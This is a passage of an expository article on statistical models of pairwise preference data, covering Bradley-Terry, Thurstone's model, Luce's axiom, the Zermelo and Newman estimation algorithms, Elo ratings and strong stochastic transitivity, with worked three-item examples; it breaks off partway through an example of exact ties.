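# Bradley-Terry and strong stochastic transitivity: models of pairwise preference data and why their orderings agree

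## Pairwise comparisons and the order behind them

Pairwise comparison data record contests between two items at a time. The items may be chess players, recipes, handwriting samples or a chatbot's answers to a question, and an item wins either by beating its opponent or by pleasing a judge more. The results are noisy because the weaker player sometimes wins, and a judge may prefer one recipe on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Ranking the items therefore requires an assumption about what lies behind the noise. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every item a single score and computes each win probability from the difference between two scores. Strong stochastic transitivity is a looser assumption, requiring only that the items have some order in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent.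 Both assume an underlying order, and much of the theory is about whether simple methods, such as counting wins, recover it.

### Thirty comparisons of three items

Suppose judges compare each pair of items A, B and C ten times. A beats B 7–3, A beats C 9–1, and B beats C 6–4.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
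| C | 1 | 4 | – | 5 |

The table appears to support the ranking A, B, C. A has the most wins, C has the fewest, and each item has a winning record against every item below it. To judge how firm that ranking is, we need to distinguish the results of these thirty comparisons from the long-run results.

Let $M_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ wins a single comparison with item $j$. If every comparison has exactly one winner, then $M_{ij} + M_{ji} = 1$, and by convention $M_{ii} = 1/2$. These probabilities form a matrix $M$ with one row and one column per item. The table contains only noisy estimates of $M$, which cannot be observed directly. If the comparisons are independent, the number of times A beats B in ten tries is binomial with success probability $M_{AB}$, and 7/10 is an estimate of that probability.

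The direct evidence for A over C is strong, but there is almost none for B over C. If A and C were evenly matched, A would win nine or more of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. If B and C were evenly matched, B would still win six or more of ten about 38% of the time.

The matrix also depends on who is judging. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper had an example of this size, which Bradley (1982) revisited in *Paired Comparisons*. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each making five comparisons per pair. Pooled over both tasters, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near-indifference. But the first taster chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons and the second taster chose it in seven of ten, so the pooled $M$, which averages over judges, describes neither taster.

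From $M$ one can compute a single summary number for each item, its average win probability:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_{ij}$$

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) describes $\tau_i$ as the probability that item $i$ beats an item drawn uniformly at random from all $n$. The draw can return $i$ itself, but this adds the same $1/(2n)$ to every item's score and doesn't change the order. If the fractions in the table were the true probabilities, $\tau_A$ would be $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.70$, with $\tau_B \approx 0.47$ and $\tau_C \approx 0.33$. Ranking by these estimates gives the same order as ranking by total wins only because every pair met equally often.

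### What "A ranks above B" can mean

All of this leaves open what the ranking is a ranking *of*. There are three candidates:

1. The order by quality score. Each item has a number $w_i$, its quality, and $M_{ij} = F(w_i - w_j)$ for some increasing function $F$, the link function. (The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function.) A ranks above B because $w_A > w_B$.
2. The majority order. A ranks above B because A beats B more than half the time, that is, $M_{AB} > 1/2$.
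3. The order by average win probability. A ranks above B because $\tau_A > \tau_B$.

The quality scores, the majority order and the averages $\tau_i$ agree in the example, but they are different claims. Quality scores are a hypothesis about where $M$ comes from, which can be false. The majority order may not exist, as voting theorists have known since Condorcet's paradox of 1785. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the paradox as a cycle in which a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. The averages $\tau_i$ always exist and give an order, apart from ties. They correspond to the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, so $\tau_i$ is also called the Borda score.

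The majority order and the order by average win probability can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose instead that A beats B 6–4, A beats C 6–4 and B beats C 9–1, and again treat the fractions as the true probabilities. The majority order is A, B, C. But $\tau_A \approx 0.57$ and $\tau_B = 0.60$, so the order by average win probability is B, A, C. B ranks first only because it beats C so often, and if C is removed, A ranks above B.

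The right order depends on the use. Someone picking the item that wins any head-to-head vote wants A, while someone sending an item out against a random opponent wants B. Work on voting tends to favor the majority order. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls the Borda method "not Condorcet-preserving" because it can pass over an option that beats every other one. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) gives a three-candidate example in which the top two swap places as they do here, and treats the swap as a drawback of a rule that takes little computation.

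No set of quality scores could have produced the altered results. If $w_A > w_B$, then C should win less often against A than against B, but C wins 40% of the time against A and 10% against B. Quality scores rule out such patterns, so the three orders agree whenever the scores exist. Shah and Wainwright observe that most models of pairwise comparisons assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the items rank by $\tau$. The main question about these models is how far the orders still agree without quality scores, and what makes them differ.

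### Why people compare instead of rating

Asking each judge for a number might seem simpler than asking for comparisons. One argument for ratings is that they contain all the information in comparisons and more. A score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields one bit, and two scores are enough to tell which is higher.

The argument assumes that people compare two things by first rating each of them, and there is decent evidence that they don't. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person was randomly assigned either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors or, for the two tasks with no correct answer, disagreements between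 people. Direct comparison did better on all seven tasks. The gap was large for distances between cities (17% errors against 46%) and small for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Comparing also took less time on every task, but the comparison group answered half as many questions. On the tagline task they spent 251 seconds on five pairs, while the rating group spent 342 seconds on ten taglines, so each comparison took longer than each rating.

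The difference between direct comparisons and converted ratings seems to depend on the type of task. In a reanalysis of six Mechanical Turk experiments, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found that the difference was largest for the more subjective tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs or judging taglines. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) that the error in estimated quality scores shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and ratings, up to constant factors. The choice between them then depends on how noisy a single answer is, which a small pilot can measure.

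In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts compare and rate the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings on a five-point scale. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but the gap remained after the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Comparisons have no units, so the researchers could not tell from them alone whether the best painting in a set was any good. To place the paintings on the five-point scale, they also needed ratings of a few paintings on which the experts agreed.

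With AI judges, pairwise comparisons can be less reliable than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot responses, rewrote the one that a language model had judged worse to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the model again. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, and the verdict implied by separate scores flipped in about 9%. When two responses were equally good by design, the models gave them identical scores at least 84% of the time but almost never called a tie in a direct comparison. Comparing two items directly magnifies small differences, including irrelevant ones. No ranking method can correct this distortion, because it is already in $M$.

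### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The statistical treatment of such data begins with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. Thurstone proposed that each specimen produces a reaction somewhere on the observer's internal scale, that this reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever specimen has the higher reaction at that moment. The farther apart two specimens are on the scale, the more consistently one beats the other, so the distance between them can be estimated from the proportion of wins. Thurstone also saw that a proportion such as .99 is a less reliable measure of distance than one such as .55. A lopsided result is good evidence about order, but near 100% a tiny change in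 the proportion corresponds to a large change on the scale. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the resulting unit of measurement "frankly subjective".

At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo was working on a different problem, how to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone meets everyone equally often. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, used what is now called the Bradley-Terry model. He gave each player a strength, chose the strengths that made the observed results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then saw little work for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived it in the 1950s may not have known of Zermelo's paper, since they did not cite it. Bradley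 came to the problem from taste tests, which have no natural measuring scale and in which a tired palate limits how many samples a person can judge at once. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which rest on the same model, came into use in the United States in the early 1960s.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the model by a third route, from an axiom about how people choose from sets of any size. The axiom constrains only the observable choice probabilities, whereas Thurstone's theory postulates hidden reactions. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's book had a table showing that his theory and Thurstone's make virtually identical predictions for pairs. Many authors now call the model "Bradley-Terry-Luce".

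Language models are the newest large source of comparisons. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use these choices to rank language models and to train reward models, which are networks that score responses.

### Two senses of "consistent"

The word "consistent" can cause confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Shah and Wainwright write that the order by $\tau$ is "consistent" with the order that strong stochastic transitivity assumes. They mean that the two orderings of the items match, which is a property of $M$ and doesn't depend on data. In the same paper, they cite earlier work showing that counting wins is "consistent" for recovering the full ranking, in the statistical sense that the probability of returning the right ranking approaches one as the number of comparisons grows. It is safer to use "agree" for orderings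 and "converge" for estimates.

In the altered results above, B overtakes A on average. As more comparisons of every pair are collected, ranking by number of wins will settle on B, A, C. That is the correct order by average win probability, but anyone who wanted the majority order will become more and more confident in the wrong answer. In the original table the two orders agree, but a small sample can still be misleading. If B's true chance of beating C is 0.6, C will still win most of their ten comparisons about 17% of the time. More data would fix that, but it won't make two orders agree if they differ in $M$ itself.

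## The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive number $p_i$, its strength, and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ equal to $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The quality score $w_i$ is the natural logarithm of the strength. Substituting $p_i = e^{w_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{w_i}$ gives the same model in terms of the logistic link function:

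$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i - w_j)}} = \sigma(w_i - w_j)$$

The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are the ratio of their strengths, $M_{ij}/M_{ji} = p_i/p_j$, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3:1 and B beats C at 2:1, then A must beat C at 6:1, a win probability of 6/7, or about 0.857, even if nobody has compared A with C. Ten items form 45 pairs, and nine ratios of strengths determine all 45 win probabilities. This makes the model attractive when data are scarce. It is also the main reason to distrust the model, since a prediction for A against C that comes entirely from their results against B could be badly wrong.

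### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of this formula, including one based on the playground game of conkers. The two best known are based on Luce's axiom and on Thurstone's noisy reactions.

To state Luce's choice axiom, let $P_T(i)$ be the probability that someone offered the whole set $T$ chooses $i$, and let $S$ be a smaller set contained in $T$. The axiom is

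$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

In other words, removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose a café's customers choose coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and milk 10%. If the milk runs out, the axiom requires coffee and tea to keep their odds of 2:1, so coffee gets two thirds of the orders. If we define $p_i = P_T(i)$ and let $S$ contain only $i$ and $j$, the axiom becomes the Bradley-Terry model, $P_S(i) = p_i/(p_i + p_j)$.

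The axiom makes implausible predictions when an option is duplicated. If coffee, tea and milk are equally popular and the café adds a second, identical cup of coffee, the axiom gives each of the four cups a quarter of the orders, so coffee's share rises from a third to a half. Luce defended the axiom only for simple decisions and expected complex choices to depend on how people group the options. Yellott considered a milder requirement, that shares should stay the same if the café duplicates *every* drink the same number of times. This is much easier to accept, and Yellott proved that it implies Luce's axiom if people choose as Thurstone described. The problem with duplicates arises only when there are at least three options, so it doesn't directly count against a model of pairs.

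In the second derivation, the noise in Thurstone's momentary reactions follows the Gumbel distribution. The reaction to item $i$ is $X_i = w_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and $P(\varepsilon_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. The item with the higher reaction wins.

The calculation is short after a change of variable. Let $E_i = e^{-X_i}$, so that the item with the *smaller* $E$ wins. Then

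$$P(E_i > t) = P(X_i < -\log t) = \exp(-t\,e^{w_i}) = e^{-p_i t}$$

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random at an average rate of $p_i$. The comparison has become a race between two alarms. To find the probability that $i$'s alarm rings first, take the density of its ringing at time $t$, multiply by the probability that $j$'s is still silent, and integrate:

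$$M_{ij} = \int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i t}\, e^{-p_j t}\, dt = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument for Gumbel noise by Thompson and Singh, who supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution is approximately normal. If it is the strongest of them, the distribution is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. This argument makes Gumbel noise possible but is hardly compelling, and pairwise data could not confirm that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott showed that other noise distributions give exactly the same win probabilities for pairs, and that only experiments that also include choices among three items single out the Gumbel.

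The noise can also come from differences between people. For human judgments of chatbot responses, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each annotator always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Annotators have different biases for or against each response, so the result depends on which annotator is randomly drawn. If the biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the Bradley-Terry formula follows as before. A win probability of 0.7 can therefore mean either that everyone prefers the first response 70% of the time or that 70% of people always prefer it, and the model fits both cases equally well.

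### Thurstone's link function

Thurstone himself assumed normal noise. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so with a suitable choice of units

$$M_{ij} = \Phi(w_i - w_j)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Within the family $M_{ij} = F(w_i - w_j)$, this model differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in the choice of $F$.

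The choice of link makes little difference for moderately uneven pairs. In the earlier example, A beats B with probability 3/4 and B beats C with probability 2/3. Thurstone's link implies that A beats C with probability 0.865, while the logistic link gives 0.857. Distinguishing the two would take several thousand comparisons of A and C.

The logistic and Thurstone links do give different predictions for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, C should beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone's. Few datasets could show which prediction is more accurate. Both links are increasing functions, so they order the items the same way for given scores.

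### What the model rules out

Let $L_{ij} = \log(M_{ij}/M_{ji})$ be the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$. In the Bradley-Terry model $L_{ij} = w_i - w_j$, so the log-odds around any triangle of items cancel:

$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0$$

The converse also holds if no win probability is 0 or 1. If we take any item $r$ as a reference and define $w_i = L_{ir}$, the triangle condition for $i$, $j$ and $r$ gives $L_{ij} = L_{ir} - L_{jr} = w_i - w_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The model therefore rules out exactly those matrices $M$ in which some triangle fails to cancel.

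The triangle condition restricts the sizes of the win probabilities, and it is much stricter than the existence of an order. In the thirty comparisons of A, B and C, the observed odds of A over B times those of B over C come to $7/3 \times 3/2 = 3.5$, but A beat C at odds of 9. If the observed fractions were the true probabilities, the Bradley-Terry model would be false, even though the order of the three items would not be in doubt. Another link function could reproduce these fractions exactly, for example with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and an increasing $F$ with $F(1) = 0.6$, $F(2) = 0.7$ and $F(3) = 0.9$. Strong stochastic transitivity is a wider class that contains every model of the form $F(w_i - w_j)$. It keeps the order but does not require the triangle condition.

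Taking exponentials turns the condition into a statement about cycles:

$$M_{ij}M_{jk}M_{ki} = M_{ik}M_{kj}M_{ji}$$

The left side is the probability that, in one comparison of each pair, $i$ beats $j$, $j$ beats $k$ and $k$ beats $i$. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. So under the model, cycles will sometimes occur by chance, but both directions must be equally likely. With the observed fractions, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.042$, while the reverse cycle has probability 0.108.

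In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Rajkumar and Agarwal identify the Bradley-Terry condition with the "time-reversibility" of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The relevant chain resembles a pub pool table where the winner stays on. One item holds the table, a randomly drawn challenger plays it, and the winner holds the table for the next game. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share of time that an item spends at the table is, in the long run, proportional to its strength. The rate at which $j$ takes over from $i$ is then proportional to

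$$p_i M_{ji} = \frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j}$$

which stays the same if $i$ and $j$ swap places. Takeovers are equally frequent in both directions for every pair, so a record of who held the table would look statistically the same played backward. If the triangle condition fails, there is a net circulation around some loop, and an observer with a long enough record could tell which way time ran.

Adding the same constant to every $w_i$, or multiplying every $p_i$ by the same factor, changes no win probability. No amount of data can therefore determine the constant, so researchers set it by convention. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the quality scores sum to zero. This is the same as giving the strengths a geometric mean of 1, as Newman (2022) does in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. An item's strength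 is then its odds of beating an average item, one with strength 1.

### Estimating the scores

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, $N_{ij} = W_{ij} + W_{ji}$ the number of times they met, and $W_i$ the total number of wins for $i$. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the results is, up to a constant,

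$$\ell(w) = \sum_{i \ne j} W_{ij} \log \sigma(w_i - w_j)$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$. Raising $w_i$ slightly therefore adds $1 - M_{ij}$ for every win of $i$ over $j$ and subtracts $M_{ij}$ for every loss:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{j \ne i} \left[ W_{ij}(1 - M_{ij}) - W_{ji}M_{ij} \right] = W_i - \sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}M_{ij}$$

At the maximum this is zero for every item, so

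$$W_i = \sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}\,\sigma(w_i - w_j)$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won. The right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted model, given the opponents it met. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding scores that make the two sides equal for every item.

Hamilton and colleagues cite a defense of this condition that doesn't rely on likelihood, which is that a team can hardly argue from its results alone that it should have expected more wins than it got. They object that this overlooks the bias that a finite set of results can have. They also describe a derivation of the model that starts from the condition. Of all the win probabilities whose expected wins match the observed wins, those of the Bradley-Terry model have the maximum entropy, which roughly means that the model assumes the least beyond the win totals.

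The equations depend on the results only through the win totals, so once the totals and the schedule are known, who beat whom does not affect the estimated scores. Suppose A had beaten B 8–2, A had beaten C 8–2 and B had beaten C 7–3. The totals would again be 16, 9 and 5, and the estimated scores would be the same as for the original table. In 1963 Bühlmann and Huber also proved the converse, that among models that give each item a strength, Bradley-Terry is the only one in which the win totals can replace the full results. Thurstone's link lacks this property because its likelihood equations weight the gaps between observed and expected wins differently for different pairs. This is a better reason to choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone than the vague one about simplicity that Hamilton recalls giving when a listener at a conference asked.

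### Zermelo's algorithm on the thirty comparisons

The likelihood equations have no general closed-form solution, but Zermelo found a simple way to solve them by repetition. Written with strengths, the equation for item $i$ is $W_i = \sum_j N_{ij}\,p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Dividing by the sum that multiplies $p_i$ gives an update rule:

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

Each iteration puts the current strengths into the right side to compute new ones. For the three items, every strength starts at 1. Each item was compared ten times with each of the other two, so every denominator is $10/2 + 10/2 = 10$, and the new strengths are $16/10 = 1.6$, $9/10 = 0.9$ and $5/10 = 0.5$.

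These are the win totals divided by ten. The second round accounts for the quality of the opposition. A's denominator becomes $10/(1.6+0.9) + 10/(1.6+0.5) \approx 8.76$, and its strength rises to $16/8.76 \approx 1.83$. B and C fall to 0.81 and 0.42. Since only ratios matter, the table below rescales the strengths to sum to 3 after each round.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
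| 1 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Further rounds leave the last row unchanged to two decimals. The solution, written as quality scores that sum to zero, is $w_A \approx 0.94$, $w_B \approx -0.16$ and $w_C \approx -0.78$.

The fit does not reproduce the observed results, and it can't, because they break the triangle condition:

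| Pair | Observed wins for the first item | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 7.51 |
| B against C | 6 | 6.51 |
| C against A | 1 | 1.51 |

The expected wins for A are $7.51 + 8.49 = 16$, as the equations require. Each expected count differs from the observed count by the same 0.51 wins because, with the win totals fixed, a three-item table can change only by shifting wins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The fit shifts them until the log-odds around the loop sum to zero. A difference of half a win in ten is well within chance, so these data give no reason to doubt the model.

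Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why repeating Zermelo's update works. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because each term $-\log(p_i + p_j)$ depends on two strengths. A logarithm lies on or below its tangent line, so replacing $\log(p_i + p_j)$ with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current point and never exceeds it. Each strength can be optimized separately in this simpler function, and the optimum is Zermelo's update. Any step that raises the simpler function raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Each round therefore improves the fit until it reaches the maximum, whatever the starting values, provided a maximum exists.

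The algorithm can be slow on large problems. Newman rearranged the same equations into a different update:

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i + p_j)}{\sum_j W_{ji}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

Newman's rule reaches the same solution as Zermelo's, and in some of Newman's tests it was more than a hundred times faster. On the three-item table, it comes within 2% of the final strengths in two rounds, while Zermelo's rule needs six. Newman updates the strengths one at a time, using each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's rule may never converge if all the new strengths are computed from the old ones and then replaced together, whereas Zermelo's rule converges either way.

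### When an item never loses

Suppose that A had won all twenty of its comparisons. The likelihood equation for A would be

$$20 = 10\,\sigma(w_A - w_B) + 10\,\sigma(w_A - w_C)$$

The logistic function is always less than 1, so the right side is less than 20 for any finite scores. Raising $w_A$ always makes the results more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum, and in this sense the estimate for A is infinite. B and C can still be compared, since their estimated odds approach 6:4, their record against each other. Newman's algorithm sends an unbeaten item's score to infinity in a single step, while Zermelo's increases it every round without limit. Software that stops Zermelo's algorithm after a fixed number of rounds will therefore report a large, finite score that is meaningless.

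Groups of items can cause the same problem. Lester Ford gave the general condition for avoiding it in 1957. However one divides the items into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Finite estimates exist, and are unique up to the added constant, if and only if this holds. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten at least once, it must be possible to get from every item to every other by following arrows.

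Hunter separates two ways for the condition to fail. If no item in one group has been compared with any item in the other, multiplying all the strengths in one group by the same factor does not change the probability of the results. If the groups have been compared but one won every time, each doubling of the winning group's strengths makes the results more probable. More comparisons between the groups can fix the second problem, but the first requires changing which items are compared.

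In the original table, B beat A three times and C beat B four times, so the arrows lead from each item to every other, even without C's single win over A. But small samples often fail the condition. An item with a true win probability of 0.9 against each of two opponents has a 12% chance of winning all twenty of its comparisons.

The standard remedy is a prior distribution, an assumption about the scores before any results come in. Newman suggests treating an item's chance of beating an average opponent as equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The density of the resulting prior on the quality score is

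$$\frac{p_i}{(p_i + 1)^2} = \frac{p_i}{p_i + 1} \times \frac{1}{p_i + 1}$$

This is the probability of one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1. Using the prior is equivalent to adding these two imaginary comparisons to every item's record, so no item is unbeaten or winless. If A won all twenty comparisons and B beat C 6–4, A's estimated odds against an average opponent would be about 10:1. This estimate depends a good deal on the imaginary loss, because the data alone set no upper limit on A's odds.

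### Elo ratings

Elo ratings estimate the same kind of scores without ever solving the full set of equations. After each game, the system compares the result with the prediction and moves both players' scores. Let $o$ be 1 if $i$ wins, 0 if $i$ loses and 1/2 for a draw. Then

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\big(o - \sigma(w_i - w_j)\big), \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\big(o - \sigma(w_i - w_j)\big)$$

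where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the observed result minus the expected one, which is what the derivative $W_i - \sum_j N_{ij}M_{ij}$ becomes when the data consist of a single game. An Elo update is therefore one small uphill step on the log-likelihood of the latest game. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, identify it as online gradient descent, a general method that processes data one item at a time and has performance guarantees even when the Bradley-Terry model is false.

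Chess uses larger units. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* has the rule as $R = R_o + K(A - E)$, where $R_o$ and $R$ are the old and new ratings, $A$ is the actual score and $E$ the expected one. In the usual logistic version,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

for a player rated $D$ points above the opponent. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10:1, so one unit of $w$ is about 174 points. On this scale, the fitted scores from the thirty comparisons put A 192 points above B and 300 above C. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76. With $K = 10$, that player gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

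Official chess ratings have not always followed the logistic formula exactly. The handbook of the international chess federation, FIDE (2003), based ratings on the normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the logistic formula as a close approximation to the official tables. The video-game rating system TrueSkill also uses the normal version. Ratings are also not always updated one game at a time. Under the rules that FIDE (2023) adopted, the federation updates the previous list with a whole month's games at once.

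The half point for a draw is a workaround, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow draws. Hunter describes extensions that allow them, including one by Davidson in which the probabilities of a win for $i$, a win for $j$ and a draw are in the ratio $p_i : p_j : \theta\sqrt{p_i p_j}$. The parameter $\theta$, estimated from the data, controls how common draws are. In Davidson's model, draws are most likely between evenly matched items.

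Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, unlike maximum likelihood estimates. Suppose two players start at 1500, with $K = 10$, and play each other twice, winning one game each. After the first game, the winner has 1505 points and the loser 1495. The second result is a slight upset, so each rating changes by 5.14 points instead of 5, and the player who won last finishes about 0.3 points ahead. Maximum likelihood gives the two players equal scores.

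This dependence on order is useful when skill changes, because recent games count for more. $K$ controls how quickly old games fade. FIDE estimates that a rating turns over in about 75 games with $K = 10$ and in about 30 with $K = 25$. But an Elo rating never settles. Even if a player's rating is exactly right, so that the average update is zero, each result still moves it up or down, and a larger $K$ means larger swings. For items that stay the same, such as fixed versions of language models, the order of the comparisons carries no information about quality, so there is little reason to accept the extra noise. Sun and colleagues describe a public chatbot leaderboard with about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Fitting all the scores at once is still easy at that size.

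## Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) keeps the order of the items but drops the triangle condition of the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers define it either by comparing whole rows of $M$ or by looking at three items at a time. The two definitions agree unless a pair of items is exactly tied, and this exception has led to some false statements in print.

### Rows and triples

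In the row form, $M$ satisfies SST if the items have an order such that, whenever $i$ ranks above $j$,

$$M_{ik} \ge M_{jk} \quad \text{for every item } k$$

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, use this definition. Row $i$ of $M$ lists item $i$'s chances against each opponent, so a higher item's row is at least as large in every column. If we list the items from best to worst, the entries never fall from left to right and never rise from top to bottom. The fractions from the thirty comparisons pass this check:

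$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.7 & 0.9 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting $k = j$ gives $M_{ij} \ge M_{jj} = 1/2$, so a higher-ranked item beats a lower-ranked one with probability at least $1/2$.

The altered results, in which A beats B 6–4, A beats C 6–4 and B beats C 9–1, fail the check. A's row is (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) and B's is (0.4, 0.5, 0.9). A's row is higher than B's in the first two columns and lower in the third, so the rows cross and neither item can rank above the other.

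The row form holds if and only if no two rows cross, so one can test it without guessing the order. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, traces this version to Peter Fishburn's 1973 paper *Binary choice probabilities*. Fishburn called it "weak independence".

The triple form is older. In the 1950s the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak wanted a theory of choice for people who choose differently when they face the same options again. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, took the terms "weak" and "strong" stochastic transitivity from B. Vail and defined the strong version without mentioning an order:

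$$\text{if } M_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } M_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } M_{ik} \ge \max(M_{ij}, M_{jk})$$

In the altered results, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.9. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.9, but A does so with probability only 0.6.

The triple form implies the row form. The main step, which Davidson and Marschak proved in a footnote, is that if $M_{ij} \ge 1/2$, then $M_{ik} \ge M_{jk}$ for every $k$. There are three cases:

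- If $M_{jk} \ge 1/2$, the triple condition for $i, j, k$ gives $M_{ik} \ge M_{jk}$.
- If $M_{jk} < 1/2 \le M_{ik}$, there is nothing to prove.
- If both are below 1/2, then $M_{ki} > 1/2$ and $M_{ij} \ge 1/2$. The triple condition for $k, i, j$ gives $M_{kj} \ge M_{ki}$, which is the same as $M_{ik} \ge M_{jk}$.

We still need to find an order. The triple condition makes the relation "wins at least half the time" transitive, and it holds in at least one direction between any two items. We can therefore sort the items by this relation, breaking ties arbitrarily. If $i$ is above $j$ in this order, then $M_{ij} \ge 1/2$, and the row inequality follows from the main step.

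Suppose that the row form holds and that no two different items tie. Then $M_{ij} \ge 1/2$ implies that $i$ ranks above $j$. If $M_{ij}$ and $M_{jk}$ are both at least 1/2, the order is $i, j, k$. Comparing rows $i$ and $j$ in column $k$ gives $M_{ik} \ge M_{jk}$. Comparing rows $j$ and $k$ in column $i$ gives $M_{ji} \ge M_{ki}$, which is equivalent to $M_{ik} \ge M_{ij}$. Together, these bounds on $M_{ik}$ are the triple condition.

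### Exact ties

With a tie, this argument can fail. Take $M_{12} = 0.5$, $M_{13} = 0.9$ and $M_{23} = 0.6$:

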